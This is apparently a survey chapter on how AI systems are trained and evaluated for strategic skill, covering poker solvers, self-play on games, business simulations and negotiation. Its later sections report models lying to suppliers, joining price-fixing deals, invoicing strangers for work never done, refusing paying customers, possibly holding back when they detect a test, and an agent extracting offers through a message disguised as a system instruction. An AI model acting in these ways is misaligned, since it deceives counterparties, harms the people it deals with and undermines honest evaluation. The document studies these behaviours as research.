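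In this example, the solver correctly solved the wrong game, and nothing in its output would reveal that. It also cannot recommend sharing the catch or going to arbitration, because neither option is in the table, and it assumes both governments see the same table. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, a 2025 work on cybersecurity, points out that traditional models often assume all players know the structure of the game and know that the others know it. But Government B may think A would never risk a clash, or may not have noticed that A is facing an election.

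Even a complete set of rules is hard to translate reliably into a formal game. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) found that showing a language model examples worked poorly, especially for games with hidden information. Adding separate steps and automatic debugging helped a lot, but according to Lehrach and colleagues, the games had at most 25 decision points. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a solver can use model-written code immediately, but only if the code has the rules right. In one of the games that Aguilar Martín built to test such code, the function that infers hidden facts passed all 8,156 checks, but the planner still lost every game. For a fishing dispute, there is no correct version of the code to check against.

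The exercise is still useful despite these problems. Human strategists also simplify, often without writing down their assumptions. A written table lets other people challenge the numbers, and a solver can quickly show which ones affect the advice. In the fishing dispute, the advice changes when the value of a clash rises above 1, so the governments know which estimate to check first. Language models can also suggest options that people have missed, as they did with tones in the fruit trades. Someone still has to judge whether the new options would work and what they would be worth.

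### Whether reasoning models still need a solver

Newer language models reason at length before they answer, which might let them do without a solver. Two-player poker is a demanding test because solvers work best in this kind of game. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models against a program that plays close to equilibrium. It found "dramatic progress" over recent years, but in March 2026 all the models still played far worse than the program.

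*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave models written guidance from expert players. Before each decision, a simple program identifies the situation and shows the model only the relevant advice. The table gives losses to the same equilibrium program, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
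| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |

Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, loses 194 ± 41 to that program, so GPT-5.5 without any help probably plays better than a specialised champion program from eight years earlier. With guidance it plays much better still, and it doesn't consult a solver during play. But it draws on solvers' knowledge indirectly, because the experts who wrote the guidance had studied solvers for years. The guidance also includes tables of how often to play each opening hand.

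Some of the unaided losses came from simple misreading. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a seven and a four, which gave it three fours, but wrote that it had a king and a queen and "complete air". Stronger models have come out since these tests in the first half of 2026, and they may make fewer such mistakes. Solvers still had an advantage at the time of the tests, but it was shrinking.

A capable model can also make its own planner. Aguilar Martín had a language model write the rules of Connect Four as code, which a search program then used to choose moves. The search program won 29 of 30 games against the same model choosing moves directly. All the language-model calls in his study cost about $2. For problems with clear rules, there is little reason for a model that can write and run code to choose every move by reasoning alone.

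A solver is less useful in open situations. A person can solve the fishing table by hand in a few minutes. A faster solver doesn't help with the hard part, which is working out how much harm a clash would do and how the other government sees it.

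## Training on many games to gain general strategic skill

Cicero and Ataraxos each needed training for one particular game. Some researchers hope to avoid this by training a single system on many games. They think that, with enough different games, the system would learn the skills they share: working out the rules of a new situation, predicting what others will do and planning ahead. It could then use those skills in a negotiation or crisis that it had not been trained for.

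### How the training works

One program generates games with different rules, goals and players, and another selects which game the learner plays next. The learner plays with or against copies of itself. The researchers then test it on games it wasn't trained on.

The choice of games matters because a learner gains nothing from a result it could already predict. If it wins a share p of its games, the variance of the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 if it wins half the time but about 0.01 if it wins 99% or 1% of the time. In a balanced two-player game, self-play keeps p close to a half because the opponent improves at the same rate. For games that the learner plays alone, the program that selects the games has to find the right difficulty.

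Doing well on the final test is stronger evidence of general strategic skill if its games differ more from the training games. A new map for a familiar game is an easier test than a game with different aims, and a trade dispute is less familiar than either.

### DeepMind's virtual worlds

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learned in XLand, a generator of three-dimensional worlds with movable objects and up to three players. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while staying out of an opponent's sight. Players know only their own goals, and the games range from pure cooperation to pure competition.

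Before using a game for training, the software had the agent and a randomly acting program each play it ten times. It kept the game if the random program did badly and the agent reliably outscored it but seldom scored highly. Early in training, the agent earned rewards for reaching a goal and then undoing it, which taught it to explore. Without this game selection and these early rewards, the agent learned nothing useful.

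After training on 700,000 games, the agent scored in every test game that a human could score in. This is a low bar, because a single moment of success counted. On a set of hand-designed games, it averaged at least 65% of the best possible score. It could also play Capture the Flag without having trained on it. When it did not know what to do, it often tried things until something worked.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to learn new rules during the test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a version of XLand with hidden rules, such as one that replaces two objects with a third when they touch. AdA had several short attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, but its network did not change. On 30 hand-designed tasks it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans complained of a lagging display that may have lowered their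 scores.

Agents trained on tasks from a more varied pool of 25 billion did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on tasks from a pool of 200 million. But AdA failed a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which people could do and XLand tasks rarely required. AdA's results are good evidence that a machine can learn to experiment, but they are no evidence that it can handle a rival, because it trained only alone or with a partner who shared its goal.

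With SIMA (2024), DeepMind moved to commercial video games. SIMA saw only the screen, used a keyboard and mouse, and learned from recordings of human play to follow short instructions such as "climb the ladder". On average, versions trained on all the games but one did nearly as well in the missing game as versions trained on that game alone. SIMA 2 (2025), built around DeepMind's language model Gemini, succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and could follow instructions in games it had not been trained on. Much of that improvement probably came from what Gemini had learned outside games. Both versions were tested on how well they followed instructions, which is a useful skill but does not require outwitting an opponent.

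### Self-play on text games

Language models can play games in writing, so researchers can test whether playing also improves their answers to ordinary questions. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train small models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game much like Anna and Ben's, and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. It rewarded the models only for winning.

After training on games, one model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had practised no mathematics. The games contain no algebra, so they probably helped the model make better use of what it had already learned from text. Late in training, it worked through a problem case by case in 72% of the games that Liu and colleagues sampled and in 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the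 solutions. Models with more prior training gained less. A version of Llama improved by 2.0 points and a DeepSeek reasoning model by 1.4 points.

The next table shows how often three versions of the first model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The base version was trained mainly to continue text, and the instruct version also received its developer's standard assistant training.

| Game | In the game training? | Base | Instruct | Base plus game training |
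|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Yes | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Three-card poker | Yes | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Simple Negotiation | Yes | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Snake | No | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | No | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | No | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

The gains over the base version are large, even in the three new games. But the base version did worse at tic-tac-toe and poker than a program making random moves, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required form. The instruct version is a fairer comparison. The game-trained model scored a few points higher than the instruct version in most games, but 13 points lower in negotiation, even though it had practised that game.

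Later studies have tried to find out which skills carry over from games to other tasks. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stratagem* that rewarding only wins teaches a model game-specific rules of thumb, such as "King beats Queen", along with methods that work anywhere. When they reran SPIRAL, the model's score on one mathematics competition fell from 50% before training to 45%. Their own method, which had GPT-4 judge how general the model's reasoning was and gave more weight to games with general reasoning, raised the score from 50% to 60%. The competition has only 40 problems, so these changes are a loss of two problems and a gain of four. GPT-4's judgments also gave the model guidance that did not come from the games.

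*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi to the training and tested the model on larger games similar to those it had trained on. Its results improved by 28.7% in Leduc hold'em and 22.9% in a harder form of Hanabi. Self-play was essential, as a version that practised poker against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games.

The same study came closer than the others to testing social skill, because it had several copies of a model answer mathematics and science questions together. Game training raised the average score from 72.5% to 76.0% when the copies debated the answer and from 79.1% to 82.2% when they worked as a team. A single copy gained 2.1 points. Game-trained models also took account of what the others had written more often. But every question had a correct answer that the whole group was trying to find, which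 is rarely true of a negotiation.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether more variety helps by having a language model invent 26 new games. A second model rewrote each game from its description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions ever produced different winners. A large model then played the games, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning before starting self-play. For comparison, the researchers had the same large model solve ordinary reasoning problems and trained the small models on an equal amount of that material. The table shows average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

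| Small model | Before | After imitation on ordinary problems | After imitation on games | After games and self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model, and self-play added at most 2.8 points. Games were slightly better training material than ordinary problems for three of the models and clearly worse for the fourth. More variety also helped. With the same amount of material, Qwen3-4B scored 59.1% after training on four families of games and 63.5% after training on 23.

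These studies support a modest form of the hypothesis, that practice on varied games helps with similar new games and, for small models, with mathematics and logic. None of them tested whether such practice helps a model negotiate with people or plan in a real conflict, which is the question that matters most for strategic capability.

### General ability from text and practical tasks

Models may also gain strategic skill from sources other than games. The text they train on contains histories of wars, advice on bargaining, game theory and millions of arguments between people. Training on practical tasks such as programming teaches a model to pursue a goal over many steps. On this view, a model that becomes generally capable will play games well as a by-product.

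The instruct model's results fit this view, and so do the previous section's poker results, in which GPT-5.5 probably outplayed a former computer champion without help. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The models matched or beat the best of 240 well-known strategies. But the game is a weak test of general skill, because textbooks have discussed those strategies for decades.

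*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were similar in how deeply they reasoned about opponents and how well they coordinated, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that competitive skill tends to come with general ability, while willingness to cooperate depends on how each developer trains its models. However, developers publish few details of their training, and some may have trained their models on games.

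AdA never learned from text, so its ability to experiment must have come from its virtual worlds. But training on text better explains why a model can discuss a fishing dispute, since games like tic-tac-toe don't teach what a fishing quota is. It also explains why models with more prior training gained less from SPIRAL. Text and games can work together if a model gains knowledge from text and practices using it in games.

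A direct comparison would give two copies of a model equal amounts of training, one on games and the other on practical tasks, and then have both negotiate with people. Li and colleagues did the training but tested the models on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning rather than negotiation, so they could have missed any strategic skill that games are especially good at teaching.

### Whether games teach the wrong habits

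The most serious objection to game training is that it may teach a model to treat every encounter as a contest. In both SPIRAL and GameSmith, even the negotiation games are zero-sum, because the player whose goods gain more value wins. If a trade gains Anna five points and Ben six, Anna loses. A model trained this way learns to refuse some deals that a sensible negotiator would accept.

In one contrary result from Yuan and colleagues, copies of a model trained only on poker worked as a team exactly as well as copies trained only on the cooperative game Hanabi, and both did better than the original model. But the teams had nothing to divide, so the copies had no reason to compete with each other.

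*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) studies games in which players have a reason to compete but can also gain by cooperating. In one of them, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, depending on the hands of rock, paper or scissors they hold in secret. The players exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each, which gives one player 50 points and the other 5, an average of 27.5. If they tell the truth and let the player who values the coins more take them all, they average 50.

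Ordinary self-play training led every family of language models tested to become greedy. The models told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. Dishonesty appeared when a model trained against a fixed partner, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly. The model being trained sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and that its partner should therefore claim fewer coins, and the partner gave in.

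The cause seems to be the training method more than the use of games. Ordinary training treats the other player as part of the scenery, whose behaviour will not change in response. Piche and colleagues tried a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes the response into account. Let A₁(t) be how much better the learner's result from round t onwards is than expected, and A₂(t) the same for its partner. The method replaces A₁(t) in the training signal with

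A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k),

where the sum covers earlier rounds k, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ, which is less than 1, gives recent rounds more weight. If the learner has been doing well, the sum is positive and the extra term rewards moves that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, the term rewards moves that hurt the partner. The learner therefore comes to return both favours and injuries.

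Two models trained this way averaged 41.6 points when they played each other in the coin game. Against a greedy player, they scored 26.2 to its 30.0, while a model trained to maximise the joint score got 17.5 to the greedy player's 50.6. A new learner trained against a fixed copy of the reciprocating model learned to cooperate with it. The method is not yet reliable, since two of eight runs ended in greedy play and a model from another family began producing malformed text.

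The choice of training partners also matters. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents learned to cooperate more by training with a wide variety of partners, without a special term in the training objective. Training can also make models too accommodating. When Arumugam and colleagues trained small language models to imitate expert play in five games, the models became easier to exploit. Further training with penalties for being exploited largely corrected this.

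All these changes in behaviour appeared inside games. No published test seems to have examined whether a model that has learned to grab coins would also bargain more selfishly on a user's behalf or lie to the user. Researchers can't infer the effect from how current models behave, because models without any known game training also deceive. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game designed to tempt one player into hiding what it knows, every leading model tested was deceptive, at rates from 6% to 100%. To isolate the effect of game training, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training, on ordinary work where honesty has a downside.

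## Measuring the strategic ability of general AI systems

A language model that plays poker well may be drawing on poker books in its training text. A test of strategic skill therefore needs situations the model cannot have memorised. It should also compare the model with skilled humans, since a win over another model is weak evidence of how the model would do against a professional negotiator. The test has to separate strategy from general ability, because a model can lose by misreading the rules or win through quick arithmetic. Its scores should also predict how well models do at other strategic tasks. No test so far seems to meet all of these requirements.

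### Newly invented betting games

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), from Princeton University and Google, dealt with memorisation in *GENSTRAT* by writing a program that invents new games. The games are larger relatives of Anna and Ben's betting game, also zero-sum and for two players. The program assembles each one from parts such as betting rounds, auctions and card swaps, and writes the rulebook. In one game, for which nobody has written a strategy guide, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight. A player can look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and players lose three points for each king they hold at the end.

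The program rejected games that were too long, favoured one seat or had parts that rarely came up. From the 2,000 games that passed, the researchers picked 50 that differed widely. They had simple programs play each one to measure five kinds of complexity:

- state space, the number of different situations a player can face
- temporal contingency, how much the best move now depends on what happens later in the hand
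- opponent dependence, how much the choice between moves depends on who the opponent is
- information, how much a player gains by taking their own hidden cards into account
- precision, how much a slightly wrong choice costs

Twelve language models then played 40,412 matches against each other. Each match was a single hand, and matches came in pairs, with the models swapping seats for the second. The difference between two models' strength scores estimates the average margin between them per hand. If one player wins three chips from the other, the margin is six, because one is up three and the other is down three. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.28 higher than Llama 3.3 70B, so it would win about 1.6 chips a hand from Llama on average.

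The last column of the table gives ratings from LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

| Model | Strength in chips per game (95% interval) | LMArena rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | 1474 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 1475 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | 1497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | 1487 |
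| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) | 1472 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) | 1502 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 1452 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | 1417 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 (−0.56 to −0.39) | 1433 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | 1441 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | 1318 |

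The top four models are too close to rank. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 3.3 to 5.6 on the eight hardest games, though about half of that increase disappears after adjusting for those games' higher stakes.

Shadarevian and colleagues could compute an equilibrium strategy for 27 of the games, and ten of the models played against it. The five frontier models roughly broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per hand, while the three weakest averaged −0.88. In the games where the researchers could score every decision, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's moves lost nothing against equilibrium play.

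Breaking even against an equilibrium player is easier than playing an equilibrium strategy. Against Ben's best defence, Anna does equally well whether she bluffs with every low card or with none, but if Ben noticed her habit, he could take her profit away. The models have a similar fault. When the researchers asked the same question ten times at points where good play requires randomness, the strongest models nearly always gave the same answer. In these games, an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per hand from this habit against the top models, assuming the models played the rest of the hand perfectly. The hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how far from perfect the models' play is in those games.

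### Whether the ranking predicts other results

The researchers next generated ten new games and finalized their predictions before any model played. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83.

They also built six quite different games: three more card games, a board game with hidden pieces, a market in which two firms compete repeatedly, and a negotiation over a four-part contract. The correlations for single games ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, and the pooled correlation was 0.95. In the negotiation, higher-ranked models took more for themselves, but their advantage in increasing the total value of the deal was less consistent, with a correlation of 0.54. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals that left them worse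 off than walking away.

General ability, as measured by LMArena ratings, does not seem to fully explain the ranking. Those ratings alone had a correlation of 0.72 with the results on the six new games, but with the ratings held fixed, the betting games still predicted the new results with a correlation of 0.90. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has the highest LMArena rating in the table but ties for fifth at the betting games, and GPT-6 Astra does better at games than its rating suggests.

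This is good evidence that the games measure something LMArena misses, but weaker evidence that they measure strategy in particular. The calculation used only ten models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena also measures which answers people like, so a stricter test of reasoning might explain more of the agreement.

### Little sign of reading the opponent

The gap between strong and weak models was widest in games where the best move depends on later events, and narrower in games where it depends on the opponent. The stronger models' lead therefore seems to come mainly from planning.

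To test this further, Shadarevian and colleagues had three language models write complete playing strategies for 20 of the games, then had models play against those strategies. When a model could read its opponent's strategy beforehand, it gained an extra 0.7 chips per game. On five solved games, GPT-5.4 exploited strategies almost perfectly after reading them, and got about 80% of the way from the worst possible response to the best without reading them.

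An AI judge also rated the reasoning behind 9,778 moves. Models that reasoned more about their own hidden cards, or further ahead, won more in the games that called for that kind of reasoning. Models that reasoned more about their opponents did not win more.

One three-card game shows how this can hurt a strong player. GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium strategy, which requires bluffing with a jack nine times in thirteen, and followed it. Llama 3.3 70B did not play the equilibrium strategy and called with its queen every time, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each bluff.

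Each match was one hand and the models remembered nothing from earlier matches, so they couldn't notice that Llama always calls, as a person would after a few hands. The study therefore can't show whether they would learn to read an opponent over time, which matters a great deal in a long negotiation. Matches also had only two players, so nobody could form an alliance. Equilibrium play is a demanding standard for the solved games, but because no humans took part, the study doesn't show how a good human card player would do on the same deals.

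### Games with several players

*CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a German card game in which four players bid for animals and try to collect sets of four. A player can also challenge another for an animal by making a face-down offer, which may include worthless money cards. The other player must accept the offer unseen or make a counter-offer. A player's final score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets, so players have to combine bidding, bluffing and saving over 50 to 60 turns.

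Seven low-cost language models played 242 games against each other and three simple programs that followed fixed rules. Gemini 3 Flash won 72.9% of its games in the main comparison. The best program, which tracked every card and payment it could observe, won 53.6% of its games and ranked above the other six models. Those models had the same information but made less use of it, and some bid against themselves or started trades when they had no money. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano wasted the least money when they won a trade, but both finished near the bottom because they spent badly overall. A test of bargaining alone would therefore have overrated them. All the models ran with little time to reason, and larger ones might do much better.

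*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included human players. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to capture two particular regions. Players see only their own territories and those next to them. Once per turn they can open a private negotiation, but the deals they make are not binding. When the researchers barred an AI player from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%, which is good evidence that alliances matter in this game.

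Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, with one person against three AI opponents in each, and won 41.5%. From the same starting positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% and a mixture of six models won 22.0%. With so few games, the human win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is too large to tell whether people or Gemini played better. The volunteers had played at most six games each, so Gemini did about as well as bright beginners, and the study does not show how it would do against experts. People and models also bargained differently, despite similar results.

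In the same study, telling the AI players to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. A model's score under one set of instructions is therefore a poor guide to the best it can do.

### Running a business

A business owner has to get good terms from suppliers, attract customers and respond to competitors. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or try to change the terms. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

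Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average results as of late September, to the nearest $100:

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,400 |

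The designers once estimated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000, far more than even the best model made. They calculated that figure rather than taking it from a person's results.

Some models did well partly by lying. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the simulated supplier matched the false price. A real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice. In a version where several models run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol suggesting a minimum price and then selling below it. A model's balance can therefore reflect its willingness to cheat as well as its skill. But cheating isn't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs found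 that GPT-6 Astra never lied.

Real shops have been harder to run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the shop lost money, and employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in its second phase, but people could still manipulate the AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. In a separate trial, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI vending agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

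In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and could not send unsolicited messages, and that all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

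GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable plan, and it turned away paying customers. An earlier version of the same model leads the simulated test, but for quite different reasons. Claude Fable 5.2 did find customers. About 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

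Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, and none took part for comparison. The result is weak evidence about what the models could do in a year. It does show that success with simulated customers does not always carry over to real ones.

Another real-money trial went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how the company gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue. One model had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and the company cancelled the invoices.

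Businesses can also fail for reasons unrelated to strategy. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general ability. A model that makes mistakes in ordinary office work will probably run a business badly even if it understands the competitors well.

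### Game tournaments and forecasting

Public tournaments between language models are easy to follow and produce clear winners. Google's Kaggle platform began a series of them in August 2025 with a chess event. OpenAI's o3 won the final against xAI's Grok 4, four games to none. Chess is a poor test of new strategic thinking, because models are trained on so much writing about it.

Results can also depend on the conditions of play. In the Risk tournament that Gemini 3.1 Pro won, Ekne found that Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its written plans, while no other model did so in more than 3.1%. This focus may have helped Gemini win, but the plans alone don't prove that. In a separate series under the same time limits, GPT-5.1 did better than newer OpenAI models. A model that plans well but slowly can lose under such limits, whereas most negotiations allow more than 90 seconds for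 a decision.

Forecasting tournaments have two advantages over games. Nobody can memorise the answer to a question about next month, and experienced human forecasters answer the same questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In October 2025, leading human forecasters scored about 0.08 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, and the best language model scored about 0.10. The institute's trend line showed models catching up around late 2026.

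A high forecasting score is evidence of one component of strategic capability, because a strategist has to predict what others will do. But predicting whether two governments will reach a deal doesn't require the ability to negotiate one with people who respond to each offer.

### What a valid test would look like

A better test would use real decisions with something at stake for everyone involved. Suppose a large company makes hundreds of similar purchases a year. It could randomly assign each one to an experienced human buyer or an AI system, giving both the same information, deadlines and authority. The company would record the price, whether the goods arrived as promised and whether the supplier still wanted its business a year later. It would also check the messages for lies, so that deals won by deception did not count as evidence of skill.

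A third group of purchases, in which the AI system would do the research and paperwork but accept the first reasonable quote, would help separate strategy from general ability. The difference between this group and the one in which the system bargained would measure what bargaining added.

The test would need to be fairly large. If prices for similar purchases have a standard deviation of 10%, then an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

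2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/2)² ≈ 390

purchases in each group. A big company could manage that. The researchers should then predict, before seeing the results, how the same systems will do at something different, such as settling insurance claims. Shadarevian and colleagues did this for new card games, and a correct prediction about real negotiations would be much stronger evidence. No government could run hundreds of comparable peace talks, so claims about diplomacy will have to rest on less direct tests.

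Staged tests are cheaper and safer, but they can overstate a model's ability. A simulated supplier may accept a story that a real one would check. Volunteers in a game have nothing at stake, so they may not try as hard as they would with their own money.

The same tests can also understate a model's strategic ability. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 give the employer's name as "Vendings and Stuff" and describe how the model's performance will be judged, so a model could easily work out that it is being tested. It might then be more careful than usual, or hold back. The employees who talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a loss were partly having fun. Ordinary customers might not have bothered, but a competitor with a lot to gain might have tried harder and for longer.

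Knowing that a situation is a game can also make a model less honest. O'Neill and colleagues report that models in a harmless-looking game engaged in deception that they would refuse if asked directly. A high rate of lying in a game may therefore overstate how often the model would lie for a real client. Researchers could measure the difference by giving a model the same negotiation twice, once as an obvious exercise and once as part of its normal work, and comparing the terms it gets and the lies it tells.

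## Negotiation and alliance-building

A good negotiator looks for terms that leave both sides better off and tries to get a good share of the gain. Both are easier for someone who can work out the worst terms the other side would accept. Most deals also depend on what people do later, so a negotiator has to make believable promises and keep enough of them that others will deal with that negotiator again. Poker and Diplomacy exercise some of these skills more than others.

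| Skill | Poker | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding gains for both sides | None to find | Two players can gain at a third's expense |
| Claiming a share | Yes, by betting and bluffing | Yes, over who takes which territory |
| Reading the other side's limits | Hidden cards, but known aims | Hidden plans, but known scoring |
| Making credible promises | No | Yes, with nothing to enforce them |
| Keeping a reputation | Hardly | Until the game ends |

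Poker programs have therefore shown skill at two of the five, against opponents whose aims they already knew. Diplomacy covers more of them, but Cicero, a program that plays it, did about as well against copies of itself when its messages were nonsense as when they made sense.

### A job offer with two issues

Suppose Anna wants to hire Ben. They have to agree on his salary and on how many days a week, up to four, he will work from home. Each of those days is worth $4,000 a year to Ben and costs Anna $1,000. Ben's work is worth $80,000 a year to Anna. If they don't agree, Ben will take another job worth $58,000 to him, and Anna will hire someone else for a net gain of $14,000.

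Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a test of language models on business-school exercises, call the amount a side gains over its fallback its surplus, and the two surpluses together the pie. With a salary of s thousand dollars and h home days, the surpluses are

Ben: s + 4h − 58

Anna: (80 − s − h) − 14 = 66 − s − h

and the pie is 8 + 3h. The salary cancels out because it only moves money from Anna to Ben.

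If Anna and Ben haggle over salary alone and meet in the middle at $62,000, each gains $4,000. With four home days and a salary of $52,000, each gains $10,000. To find that deal, they have to discover that home days matter more to Ben than to Anna. But if Ben tells her how much he wants them, she may offer $43,000, which leaves him only $1,000 better off than the other job would. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes such tensions as common to the main theories of negotiation.

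With four home days, any salary between $42,000 and $62,000 leaves both sides better off than their fallbacks. An even split would put the salary at $52,000, so better bargaining could gain Ben at most another $10,000. A better fallback would also help him, without any extra skill. If the other job were worth $68,000, an even split would raise his total in salary and home days from $68,000 to $73,000. If it were worth more than $78,000, no negotiator could find terms that suited both sides.

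### Agents bargaining with agents

Researchers led by Michelle Vaccaro of MIT had 253 people write instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). All the agents ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, so the instructions were the main difference between them. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues (MIT Sloan, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, 2026).

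Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached more deals. Agents instructed to be dominant got a larger share of the value in the deals they reached, but those deals created less value overall. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to use ruthless tactics, did poorly because others kept walking away.

The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its aims, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. It reached a deal in 81% of them and ranked in the top tenth for the value it created, the share it claimed and the satisfaction of the agents it dealt with.

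Another agent, Inject+Voss, claimed the most value by sending a message disguised as a system instruction. In it, the agent asked its counterpart to list three offers, from its opening one to its best, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. In the job example, this would be like Ben getting Anna to write down $62,000. Few people would fall for this, so the result is poor evidence of how the agent would do against humans.

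The contest's scoring somewhat favoured warmth because the rankings included the other agent's satisfaction. GPT-4o-mini was also trained to be a pleasant assistant, so it may respond to friendliness more than a hard-headed buyer would.

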